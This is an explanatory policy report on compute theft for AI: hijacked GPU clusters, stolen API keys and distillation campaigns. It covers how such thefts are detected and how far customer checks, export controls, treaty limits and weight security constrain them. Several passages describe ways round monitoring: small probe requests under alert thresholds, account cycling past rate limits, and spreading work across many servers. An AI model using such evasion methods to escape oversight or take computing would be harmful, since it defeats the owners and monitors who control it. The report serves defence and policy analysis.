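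The researchers' defence checks the identity of the person asking before the agent starts work. It cut the success rate of attacks targeting hardware from 77% to 13% and barely affected legitimate tasks. The test was fairly easy for this defence because its rules allowed anonymous attackers only to look up a resource's status. The remaining attacks presumably succeeded because the small model that screens requests did not classify them as using a resource.

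An agent can use only as much computing as its owner allows, which will rarely be enough for a large training run, though it might well cover an afternoon of fine-tuning.

### Distillation through false and stolen accounts

A thief can also train a model on answers taken from a stronger one. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive part of the work, which is producing a model that can give good answers.

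Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic gave further figures in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English.

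The last column of the table gives the estimated time one server with eight H100s would need to train a 32-billion-parameter model on the answers, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and 40% of the server's rated speed.

| Accused party | Exchanges | Period | Training time on one server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed (Google's case) | 100,000 | Not given | 3 hours |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days, March to April 2026 | 13 hours |
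| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days, June to July 2026 | 5 days |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | 17 days |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 million | Up to February 2026 | 22 days |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 32 days |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 7 months |

Many of these exchanges probably never became training data. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

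It is also unclear how much of this computing was stolen. According to Anthropic, the resellers behind these campaigns open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use API keys that belong to real companies, but it does not say how many exchanges came through each route. Google's case may have involved no stolen computing, because Google describes such campaigns as using legitimate access in ways that break its terms.

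Anthropic says that the resellers often save the conversations passing through their services, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. A reseller using stolen keys can therefore sell the same answer twice, first to a subscriber and then to an AI developer.

None of the three developers named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access limits to collect answers. That supports Anthropic's account, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

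The accused companies already had capable models and large numbers of chips. Distillation would be much less useful to someone starting from nothing, but a small group could start with an open-weight model and use a stolen key and a hijacked server to do it on a modest scale. At $25 per million tokens, collecting 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would add $5,000 to the key owner's bill. The resulting model would not match the one that produced the answers, but it might improve considerably at a narrow task. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers, while the company's own experiments suggest that some dangerous abilities can.

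### Cheaper training and free weights

The compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, so every estimate based on older models overstates how much the thief would need. Pilz and colleagues report that the requirement for image recognition halved every nine months. If language models followed the same rate, their requirement would fall 40-fold in four years. Matching GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, would then take 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, or 46 days on the thief's 1,000 A100s.

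That rate comes from image-recognition models and data ending in 2022, so it may not hold for language models. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb and does about as well as the original GPT-4 on common tests. The computing needed for that level of performance therefore fell sixfold in a little over two years, somewhat more slowly than for image recognition. The thief's GPUs would need ten months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Covenant-72B used almost exactly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it scored 67% on MMLU, far below the 86% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Much of the progress comes from good data and experienced engineers, which a thief doesn't get by hijacking GPUs.

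Falling training costs also reduce the incentive to train a model on stolen computing, because the same progress helps developers who release their weights. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so by 2025 anyone who wanted a model comparable to GPT-4 could download one instead of keeping 1,000 hijacked GPUs running for ten months. Training on stolen machines would make more sense if developers stopped releasing strong models. Even then, a group able to control that many GPUs for that long might find it easier to steal a finished model's weights.

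## How the thefts are noticed and ended

How long a thief can keep using stolen computing depends mostly on who sees the cost and how soon. The table compares ten of the cases. "Unclear" means the published accounts don't settle the point. The last column is inferred from who controls the keys or machines.

| Actor | What it took | Scale | How long the stolen work ran | How it came to light | Who could end it |
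| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andariel, 2017 | A company's server, for mining | About $25,000 in Monero | Unclear | Unclear | The owner; nobody outside |
| Unknown, 2020 | Academic data centres' processors, for mining | Two incidents | Unclear | Unclear | The data centres; nobody outside |
| Unknown criminals, ShadowRay | Ray clusters, mostly for mining | Hundreds of clusters | Campaign of about 7 months; time per cluster unclear | Oligo Security found it | Cluster owners, or the cloud company if they rent |
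| IronErn440, ShadowRay 2.0 | Ray clusters, mostly for mining | Over 1,000 nodes in the largest | Campaign of perhaps 14 months; time per cluster unclear | Oligo Security found it | Cluster owners, or the cloud company if they rent |
| Supplier to Jet Night, 2026 | API keys | Over 500,000 calls, nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours for the calls | Unclear | Key's owner or model provider |
| Unknown, May 2026 | A cloud identity with access to hosted models | Nearly 200,000 requests | 2 minutes before a rate limit slowed it; total unclear | Unclear | Account holder, cloud company or model provider |
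| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | An API key | One key | About 3 weeks | Anthropic reported it | Key's owner or Anthropic |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Several API keys | 42 organisations targeted | About a month | Anthropic reported it | Keys' owners or Anthropic |
| Unnamed intruder, April 2026 | AI services and machines in a Google Cloud account | Several machines with 48 virtual processors | Unclear | Unclear | Account holder or Google Cloud |
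| UNC6508 (suspected), 2026 | Cloud machines, for an open-weight model | Unclear | Unclear | Google reported it | Account holder or cloud company; no AI company |

These durations cover only the stolen work, which can be much shorter than the intruder's stay in the network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 エグゼクティブ エディション* (2026) puts the median stay in its 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 in the previous period. It links the rise to groups that stay hidden for a long time, often on network-edge devices that lack normal monitoring. UNC6508 spent 26 months inside one university, but nobody has published how long the models it is suspected of running ran anywhere. Stolen work can also continue after the intrusion ends if the intruder copied an API key.

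### What the victim sees

The same amount of stolen AI work can cost one victim 200 times as much as another. Take the 48 million tokens a day that 28 agents could write on a server with eight H100s:

| Where the thief gets the work done | Extra cost to the victim per day |
| --- | --- |
| A hosted model that charges by the token | $3,600 |
| A cloud server that the thief starts | $576 |
| A server that the victim owns and isn't using | $17 |

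The first row uses the launch prices of Claude Opus 4.5 and ten input tokens for each output token, and the second uses $3 per GPU-hour. The third assumes the server draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 when busy, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The models would not be equally good, but the cost gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A victim who already rents the server at a fixed price would pay nothing extra.

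This is why mining on idle machines can go on for so long, while theft from a hosted model can cause a spike in charges within hours. Google draws this contrast in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. But charging by the token doesn't guarantee quick discovery. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist used stolen keys for weeks, probably because they needed far less computing than a reseller with thousands of customers.

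No AI company can monitor or shut down a model that a thief installs on a victim's machine. If the victim rents the machine from a cloud company, that company can see that it is running and how much data goes in and out, and can shut it down, but cloud companies don't normally look at what their customers compute. If the victim owns the machine, there is no cloud company to monitor it or shut it down.

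### Spending alarms

A company without an alarm may learn of the theft only from its invoice, which Infor.pl calls a late warning. If invoices are monthly, a theft that starts on a random day runs for about 15 days on average before the bill arrives. At $100,000 a day, that comes to $1.5 million. PYMNTS's *The CFO’s Guide to LLMjacking* says companies did not design their checks on outgoing payments for charges that build up at machine speed.

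A spending alarm warns the customer when charges pass a set amount. Suppose a company spends about $10,000 a day on AI, give or take $1,000, and sets the alarm at $13,000 to avoid false warnings. A thief who uses $100,000 a day will trip it, but one who uses $2,000 a day probably won't. That $2,000 still buys about 27 million output tokens a day, more than half of what the 28 agents would write. At a company that spends ten times as much, a thief could take ten times as much without tripping the alarm, which could be one reason thieves prefer big companies. Allan Juma of the security company ESET says that large telecoms companies and banks are the main targets in South Africa, though he admits that there is little data from the country (Tredger, 2026, *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*).

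Alarms can also be too slow. If the whole Jet Night bill came from those eight hours, the victim was losing about $2,000 a minute. Cloud billing figures often lag several hours behind actual use, and a six-hour lag would have cost $750,000. A standard budget alert only sends a message. A hard cap would stop the charges, but it would also stop the company's own AI services, so many companies will hesitate to set one. Separate caps for each key are a reasonable compromise, since a theft would then shut down only the program that uses the stolen key.

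Watching for changes in use is often better than watching for large charges. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Mandiant advises companies to watch for anyone switching on new AI services, as intruders did in several of its cases. If a company doesn't use AI, any AI use on its account is worth investigating.

Some thieves reveal themselves by using up the victim's quota. In its first LLMjacking case, Sysdig warned that attackers who do this can block the owner from using the models, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. In one of Google's later cases, an intruder drained a company's quotas to serve customers of a resale operation called newapi.pro. The intruder had registered an internet address that resembled that of one of the company's internal machines, so the traffic may have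 looked harmless in the logs, but failed requests from the company's own staff would have been harder to ignore.

### GPU allowances and expiring keys

A GPU allowance limits a theft before it starts. However, @IT reports that the intruder of April 2026 applied for a larger allowance through the cloud's quota service, so the limit is much stronger if a second person has to approve every increase. An allowance doesn't protect GPUs that are already running, and a company that trains models needs a large one anyway. Hosted models have separate limits.

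Those limits work best when they cover the whole organisation, because an intruder who can create new accounts can get around a limit on each account. TechRadar describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get past rate limits, while tracking the damage on the victim's billing page.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of what a thief steals. Unlike an ordinary key, a short-lived one expires, perhaps after an hour, and the user must prove their identity again to get another. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) describes how this slowed down UNC4899, the North Korean group also known as TraderTraitor, in a theft of cryptocurrency:

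1. The hackers found long-term keys to the company's Amazon cloud account on an employee's computer.
2. The company's rules allowed sensitive actions only with temporary credentials, so the long-term keys were not enough.
3. To get temporary credentials, the hackers needed the employee's second login device. They couldn't register their own, because that also required an existing device.
4. They then probably stole the employee's session cookies, which are small files that keep a browser logged in. The employee had already passed the checks, so the cookies let the hackers in.

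The group still stole several million dollars. In another theft, which Google attributes to the same group, a second login step blocked the hackers until they found that the account they had taken over could turn it off. They turned it back on afterwards to avoid notice. Neither theft targeted computing resources, but an intruder looking for GPUs would face the same obstacles and could get around them in the same ways.

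An hour is also long enough for a thief to find and use a key. In a test by Entro Labs, described by GBHackers (2025), researchers published working Amazon cloud keys on public sites. Strangers began to probe them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. A thief who found a new one-hour key after 17 minutes would have 43 minutes left to use it, which is enough time to run up a large bill, or to create a permanent account if the key's permissions allow it.

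Cloud companies can search public sites for leaked keys and disable them automatically, as Google Cloud does for customers who opt in. This has to happen within minutes to be of much use. It doesn't prevent intrusions through weak or missing credentials, which made up 47.1% of the total in Google Cloud's figures for the first half of 2025, compared with 2.9% for leaked credentials. All the published percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 34 incidents, in which case the 2.9% would be a single leak. Searching public sites also misses keys that thieves copy directly from a developer's computer.

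### Giving every job an owner

Another defence is to require a named owner for every machine and every job, and to stop any that nobody claims. This is a good way to catch machines that an intruder starts in a part of a cloud account that nobody checks. It also helps catch unauthorised jobs that add very little to the victim's bill, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a higher charge.

Labels alone are weak, since an intruder can copy them. Help Net Security mentions an intruder's account disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills, the kind of account a busy administrator would leave alone. Asking the supposed owner whether the job is theirs works better. Shared clusters need this check for each job, because every hijacked Ray cluster had an owner, but the miner ran as one job among many.

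This defence is hardest to apply when a real employee or program does the work for an outsider. If a company's AI agent fine-tunes a model for a stranger, as agents did in tests by Zeng and colleagues, the records correctly identify the agent, but they would also need to show who requested the job. A stolen key causes the same problem, because requests made with it carry the name of the program the key belongs to.

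A list of owners is also useful after a theft is discovered, because stopping the work may not remove the intruder. @IT reports that the intruder of April 2026 created a new account with wide permissions and exported its key. Cancelling the developer's leaked token would therefore not have been enough. Another group, which Google calls UNC6993, tried to generate extra API keys as soon as it got in. If the owner cancels only the first key, the charges may start again.

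### Telling mining from AI work

A computer can also look for mining by its behaviour. A miner repeats the same calculation all day, so its use of the GPU is unusually steady. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, built a detector on this idea, using one Windows PC with a gaming card. He first compared three configurations of a mining program with a 3D design program, a video game and a GPU benchmark, which is a program that pushes the card to its limit to measure its speed. Four measurements looked useful:

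- The miners kept the GPU about 92% busy on average, and never less than 85%. Some legitimate programs did the same, so this was not enough by itself.
- The miners filled at least 96% of the card's memory. The legitimate programs averaged less than 79%.
- The miners' GPU load hardly varied. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it strays from the average, stayed below 3.1, compared with at least 4.7 for the legitimate programs other than the benchmark.
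- The miners used a nearly constant amount of the computer's main memory, between 3.1 and 4.2 gigabytes.

Tanana combined these into a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no checks, and tried it on new programs. It caught eight of ten miner configurations, missing two that were set up to vary their load. It also wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, which was another benchmark.

The samples are too small to measure accuracy precisely. Eight detections out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%, and one false alarm out of five with a false-alarm rate of under 1% to 72%. The miners were also all ordinary mining software popular with criminals, not live malware.

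Tanana knew of only two earlier papers on detecting GPU mining, and both reported better results. Pott and colleagues trained a classifier on the GPU's power use, temperature, fan speed, memory use and load, and detected 99.86% of GPU miners. Tanana objects that temperature and fan speed partly measure the same thing, and that temperature also depends on the room and the card. The other system, MagTracer, measures the magnetic field a GPU produces when it draws heavy current. It caught more than 98% of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false alarm rate below 0.7%. An intruder who controls the computer can't tamper with a separate sensor, but somebody has to install one at every server.

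Because most GPU jobs are legitimate, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If a company runs 1,000 legitimate jobs and one miner, a false-alarm rate of 20% produces 200 false alarms. MagTracer's rate would produce at most seven, which a person could check in a morning.

None of this shows that the methods would work on an AI cluster. Tanana says it is unclear whether his detector could spot a miner running next to AI training. One of his best clues would probably fail on an AI cluster, because common software for serving AI models reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance, even when nobody is using the model. Communication between GPUs may be a better clue, since training needs a lot of it and mining needs hardly any. The load from a model that answers questions rises and falls with the number of requests.

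Clues like these might distinguish mining from AI work, or training from inference, as the cloud monitoring proposed by Heim and colleagues would need to do. But they can't tell a thief's AI work from the owner's, because the two behave much alike. Behaviour-based detection will therefore become less useful as thieves move from mining to AI, at least on machines whose owners also use AI. It should still work well on web servers that have no reason to run a model.

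### Can a large theft stay hidden?

The known cases include only thefts that somebody noticed, so they can't show that large thefts always come to light. Suppose that half of all thefts are easy to notice and half are hard to notice, and that victims discover 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The published record would then contain nine easily noticed thefts for every one that was hard to notice. Similarly, Google's Jamie Collier told Infor.pl that his team had seen only a handful of LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem. Theft has probably increased, but more people are also looking for it.

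Theft is harder to notice when AI use is growing. John Hultquist says in LB.ua that this is the best time for hackers to slip into companies' accounts and servers, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use. If a company's GPU use grows by 10% a month, the theft of 5% of its capacity looks like two weeks of growth.

The largest hijacked Ray cluster is the best evidence that a large theft can escape notice. Miners were running on over half of its nodes when Oligo's researchers looked, although the owner may have noticed and failed to stop them. Most of those processors were cheap, whereas 1,000 GPUs would rent for $72,000 a day at $3 an hour each. Even in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, where 1,000 is only 1%, somebody is probably waiting to use them.

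A theft is hard to hide when it is large compared with what the victim normally uses. Most victims use too little computing to hide a big training run. Finished models are much easier to run unnoticed. If a thief spread the 10,000 agents of the earlier example over 360 companies, no owner would see more than one busy server.

Any of 360 owners could then catch the thief on a given day. If each owner had a 5% chance per month of finding the intruder and telling a security company, the company would receive about 18 reports a month, and the first would probably come within days. But one report would not reveal the size of the operation unless investigators could connect it to the others. For example, Google's published sighting of UNC6508's models would fit an operation with anywhere from two to two hundred servers.

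## Customer checks, export controls and treaty limits on computing

Governments can try to control AI computing when someone opens a cloud account, when a chip crosses a border, when a cluster grows very large, or when a developer decides whether to publish a model. To test most of these controls, suppose a North Korean group breaks into an American engineering company's cloud account and uses it to run an open-weight model on a server with eight H100s. The company is real, pays its bills and has broken no rules.

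### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, mainly to catch money launderers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into FLOP.
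2. An automatic warning goes off when a customer approaches a set threshold, for example at 50% and 80% of it.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and asks what the computing is for.
4. The provider looks for warning signs, such as money of unclear origin or links to a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. North Korea was on that list in 2023.
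5. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government, which can order it to cut them off.

Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, so that only a handful of developers would face the full check. That training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 14 million H100-hours, which would take the server in the example 200 years. The million-dollar theft of API keys involved less than a 500th as much computing. The proposal also leaves out inference, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that could help with chemical weapons or hacking need far less compute.

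US law has moved only part of the way towards such a scheme. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train very capable models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders, which Heim and colleagues treat as a first step towards wider oversight. Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reporting duty, in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

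Even a strict version of these rules would not stop the group in the example. The engineering company passed its identity check long ago, and its name, tax number and directors are all genuine. The 2024 rule would have been even less effective, because its identity checks were meant for foreign customers and the account belongs to an American company. Thieves can also use other people's accounts on a large scale. A man arrested in Ukraine in 2024 reportedly used about 1,500.

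Egan and Heim expected customers to evade the threshold by splitting a large job among several providers or hiding behind shell companies. American banks have a similar problem with customers who break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customer lists, perhaps with a technique called private set intersection, which reveals only the names that two lists share. This could expose a front company that rents from five providers, but not a thief who uses five hijacked accounts, because those accounts belong to five unrelated companies.

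Customer checks are still useful because hijacked accounts are a poor substitute for a large contract. A front company that tried to rent thousands of GPUs with cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea would have to prove who owns the company and where its money comes from.

The checks are also more useful when providers combine them with monitoring of large jobs. Heim and colleagues point out that customers can fake names, addresses and device details, but can hardly alter billing records that show which hardware they requested and for how long. If an account is hijacked, checking its identity details won't expose the thief because they belong to the real customer, but the billing records will still accurately show the hardware use.

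Under the procedure Heim and colleagues outline, a customer who asks for hardware suited to the largest training runs would have to declare what it was for, and the provider would then check whether the machines' activity matched. If someone used the engineering company's account to request 2,000 GPUs, the provider could phone the company and learn that it had ordered nothing. This is a good defence against a large stolen training run, but not against smaller thefts, because no provider will phone a customer about one extra server.

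Any such scheme also depends on providers taking it seriously. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Cloud companies have a similar reason to be reluctant, because they lose income whenever they turn away a customer.

### Export controls and remote access

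Export controls are meant to prevent rivals from obtaining the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In January 2026 it loosened them somewhat by agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, case by case. The rules for North Korea are much stricter and cover almost all computer hardware.

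Most of these rules concern where a chip goes. In 2023 Egan and Heim found that Chinese companies could still use controlled chips through the cloud, and members of Congress have been trying to close this gap since. A bill from July 2023 would have banned support for remote use of these chips by anyone in China or Macau. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access much as it regulates exports. To become law, the bill also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature.

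In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that cloud providers may already need a licence to rent chips to a customer from a country such as China if they know the customer will use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They feared it would push those customers to Chinese suppliers, over whom the United States has no influence. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

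The hijacked server in the example complies with all of these rules. Its chips never leave the United States, the cloud company rents them to a permitted customer, and neither company knows that a North Korean group is using them. A rule against knowingly selling access does not apply to the victim, which has sold nothing. A remote-access law might make the thief's conduct illegal under one more statute, but that is unlikely to deter someone who already breaks into companies for a sanctioned state.

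The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for export-controlled chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software for this purpose, which customers could choose to install.

In a typical design, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

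Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals in cables travel more slowly than light does in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If a chip sold to a customer in Texas never replies quickly enough to a computer there, somebody may have smuggled it abroad.

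The chips in the example would answer promptly from the right city, and the thief's location would not affect the result, since the check measures only the distance to the chip. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed periodically, but these would not stop the thief either, because the rightful owner would renew the licence.

Export controls indirectly limit stolen computing by keeping most of the best chips in places where an owner can switch them off. A government that hijacks 10,000 H100s loses each one as soon as its owner notices, whereas it could use its own for years. But by making chips harder to buy, the controls also make a hijacked server more valuable to a group that can't get chips legally.

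### Treaty limits on large clusters

No treaty limits AI computing yet, but researchers have drafted several. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer one of the most detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans until developers know how to make it safe. Under their draft:

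- Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Countries would declare every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring.
- Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored, provided that nobody links them together or moves them around to avoid the rules.

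Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, or five years at 40% of that speed, which makes a banned training run on one undeclared cluster of this size impractical.

The table applies the cluster limit to amounts from the known cases and the earlier examples. It counts each chip by its rated speed and assumes that the machines are outside a large data centre. In a cloud company's data centre, even a single server would be part of a much larger cluster that the country would have to declare.

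| Computing | Equivalent in H100s | Would the owner have to declare it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten V100s, enough for many harmful campaigns | About 1 | No |
| One server with eight H100s, running 28 agents | 8 | No |
| One Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s | 18 | Yes |
| Five servers for a stolen five-trillion-parameter model | 40 | Yes, if they stand together |
| The largest hijacked Ray cluster, if its whole rental value was in A100s | 27 to 47 | Yes |
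| 1,000 hijacked A100s in one place | 315 | Yes |
| 360 separate servers, running 10,000 agents | 2,900 | No, if each owner has only one |

The other proposals would leave even more machines undeclared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest ban on training, in the MIRI draft, begins at 10^24 FLOP, and the loosest begins at 10^27. Two of the others would regulate clusters by speed. *A Narrow Path* (2025) would start at 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would start at ten times that speed.

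A treaty of this kind would do more against stolen computing than customer checks or export controls, at least on declared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure monitored ones are not used for anything forbidden. For the third task, they describe tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic outside the chips, and spot checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job. Inspectors can use these methods to find out what the chips are doing, whoever is using them. A thief who started a large training run on a declared cluster would have to hide it from inspectors as well as from the owner. Breaking into the owner's software would not let the thief control a separate power meter. As a last resort, the operator can cut power to the whole site.

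*Keep the Future Human* proposes something similar, with hardware that reports its computing use directly to an international agency. The agency's count would include stolen operations, but they would still be reported under the hardware owner's name.

The MIRI draft would do little against stolen inference. It generally permits running existing models, and its monitoring would first establish whether chips are doing that or training new ones. The group in the example is running an existing model, so inspectors would see a permitted use. Scher and colleagues chose to focus on training, and say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also warn that such controls would become necessary if somebody had already trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

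Small clusters are the other gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 draws around 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that shows up in satellite images. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment.

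Hijacked machines are difficult to find for a different reason. They sit in buildings that nobody has hidden, and an inspector who visited would find an honest company with the right number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out of their analysis ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, which are the best chips most hijacked computers have.

Many small thefts could add up to a banned training run. Three hundred servers with eight H100s each could do 10^24 FLOP in 12 days at 40% of their rated speed. Training across so many sites is inefficient, so the run would take about five weeks, by Epoch AI's extrapolation. Owners would not have to declare any of the servers. But the thief would have to find 300 of them and, if owners noticed after ten days, replace about 30 a day. The model could also have at most 40 billion parameters if each server had to hold a full copy. Scher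 and colleagues included a memory limit in their definition of a cluster partly to prevent this sort of training.

The gap will also widen as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

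### Protecting a model's weights

Developers can also try to protect model weights so that a thief has no dangerous model to run. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the think tank RAND, argues for this in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cites estimates that stealing the weights would save a thief $78 million in training costs for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Protecting the weights works equally well whether the thief buys, rents or hijacks the chips.

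The law now partly covers the security of large AI models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. In January 2025, the US government adopted a rule requiring export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

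Good security against a state is very difficult to achieve. Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. The spies used it against more than 200 of those organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had undetected access for about 14 months. Heim and colleagues say that ordinary cloud security is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

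Nevo adds that machine-learning software is less secure than most, and that the instructions for some essential tools warn against using them in a secure environment. Ray went years without requiring a login to submit jobs, which fits this description well.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend putting protections in place before anyone develops a model that needs them, because a government can do much less once somebody has stolen the weights. The owner of a hijacked server can switch it off, but the thief can then copy the weights to another machine.

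### The dispute over open-weight models

Securing a model's weights does not help if the developer publishes them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher argue that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious people, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. They doubt that better defences would solve the problem, because some weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at MIRI and start from the view that current AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, but this argument does not depend on that view.

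Stolen computing somewhat strengthens their argument, because a group that hijacks a server can run such a model without paying for the machine or answering a seller's questions.

Supporters of openness point out that most people who download a model have legitimate uses for it. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a small firm can adapt one cheaply. Independent researchers can study the weights and find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Security teams can test their own systems without a provider refusing their requests. If all the best models were closed, a few companies would decide who could use them and for what.

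Supporters also argue that an open model's harm should be measured by what it adds to the tools criminals already have. The known cases give this argument some support. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist used stolen keys to do weeks of damage with Claude, a closed model, but nobody has published what UNC6508 achieved with the open-weight models it is suspected of running. This comparison is biased, though, because Anthropic could read the requests to Claude, while no company could read those to UNC6508's models.

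Another argument for openness is that restrictions in one country might only change where the models come from. If American developers stopped publishing weights, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China could continue. US policy has so far favored openness. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models without restricting them for now. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release more open-weight models.

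Much of the disagreement over withholding models arises because people have different harms and models in mind. A developer that withholds its next model will not prevent phishing, because existing models already write good phishing emails. The case for withholding is much stronger for a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, since a single misuse could be disastrous and nobody can undo the release.

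A company can also withhold a model's weights temporarily. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months to a year, defenders have that long to use a new closed model to find and fix software flaws before thieves can run something similar on a hijacked server. A few months would help much less against a new pathogen. The delay lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

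Even in the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues accept that models already released will stay in use. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Turning Covenant-72B into a chat model took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is well under their limit of 10^23 FLOP and too little even to require a report. Training away a model's refusals usually takes far less, so a thief with one hijacked server could do it without exceeding any of the draft's limits on training.

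### Which controls affect training or inference

The table covers only hijacked machines. Customer checks and export controls do more to hinder people who try to buy or rent chips, and the provider of a hosted model can still refuse requests made with a stolen key.

| Control | Large training run on hijacked machines | Inference on hijacked machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer checks alone | No effect | No effect |
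| Customer checks with monitoring of large cloud jobs | Can stop it above the threshold | No effect |
| Chip export controls, remote-access laws and location checks | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Treaty with monitored clusters | Can stop it on declared clusters | Almost no effect |
| Security for closed models' weights | No effect on training from scratch | Keeps those models off hijacked machines |
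| Withholding new weights | No effect on training from scratch | Keeps new models off hijacked machines, at least for a time |

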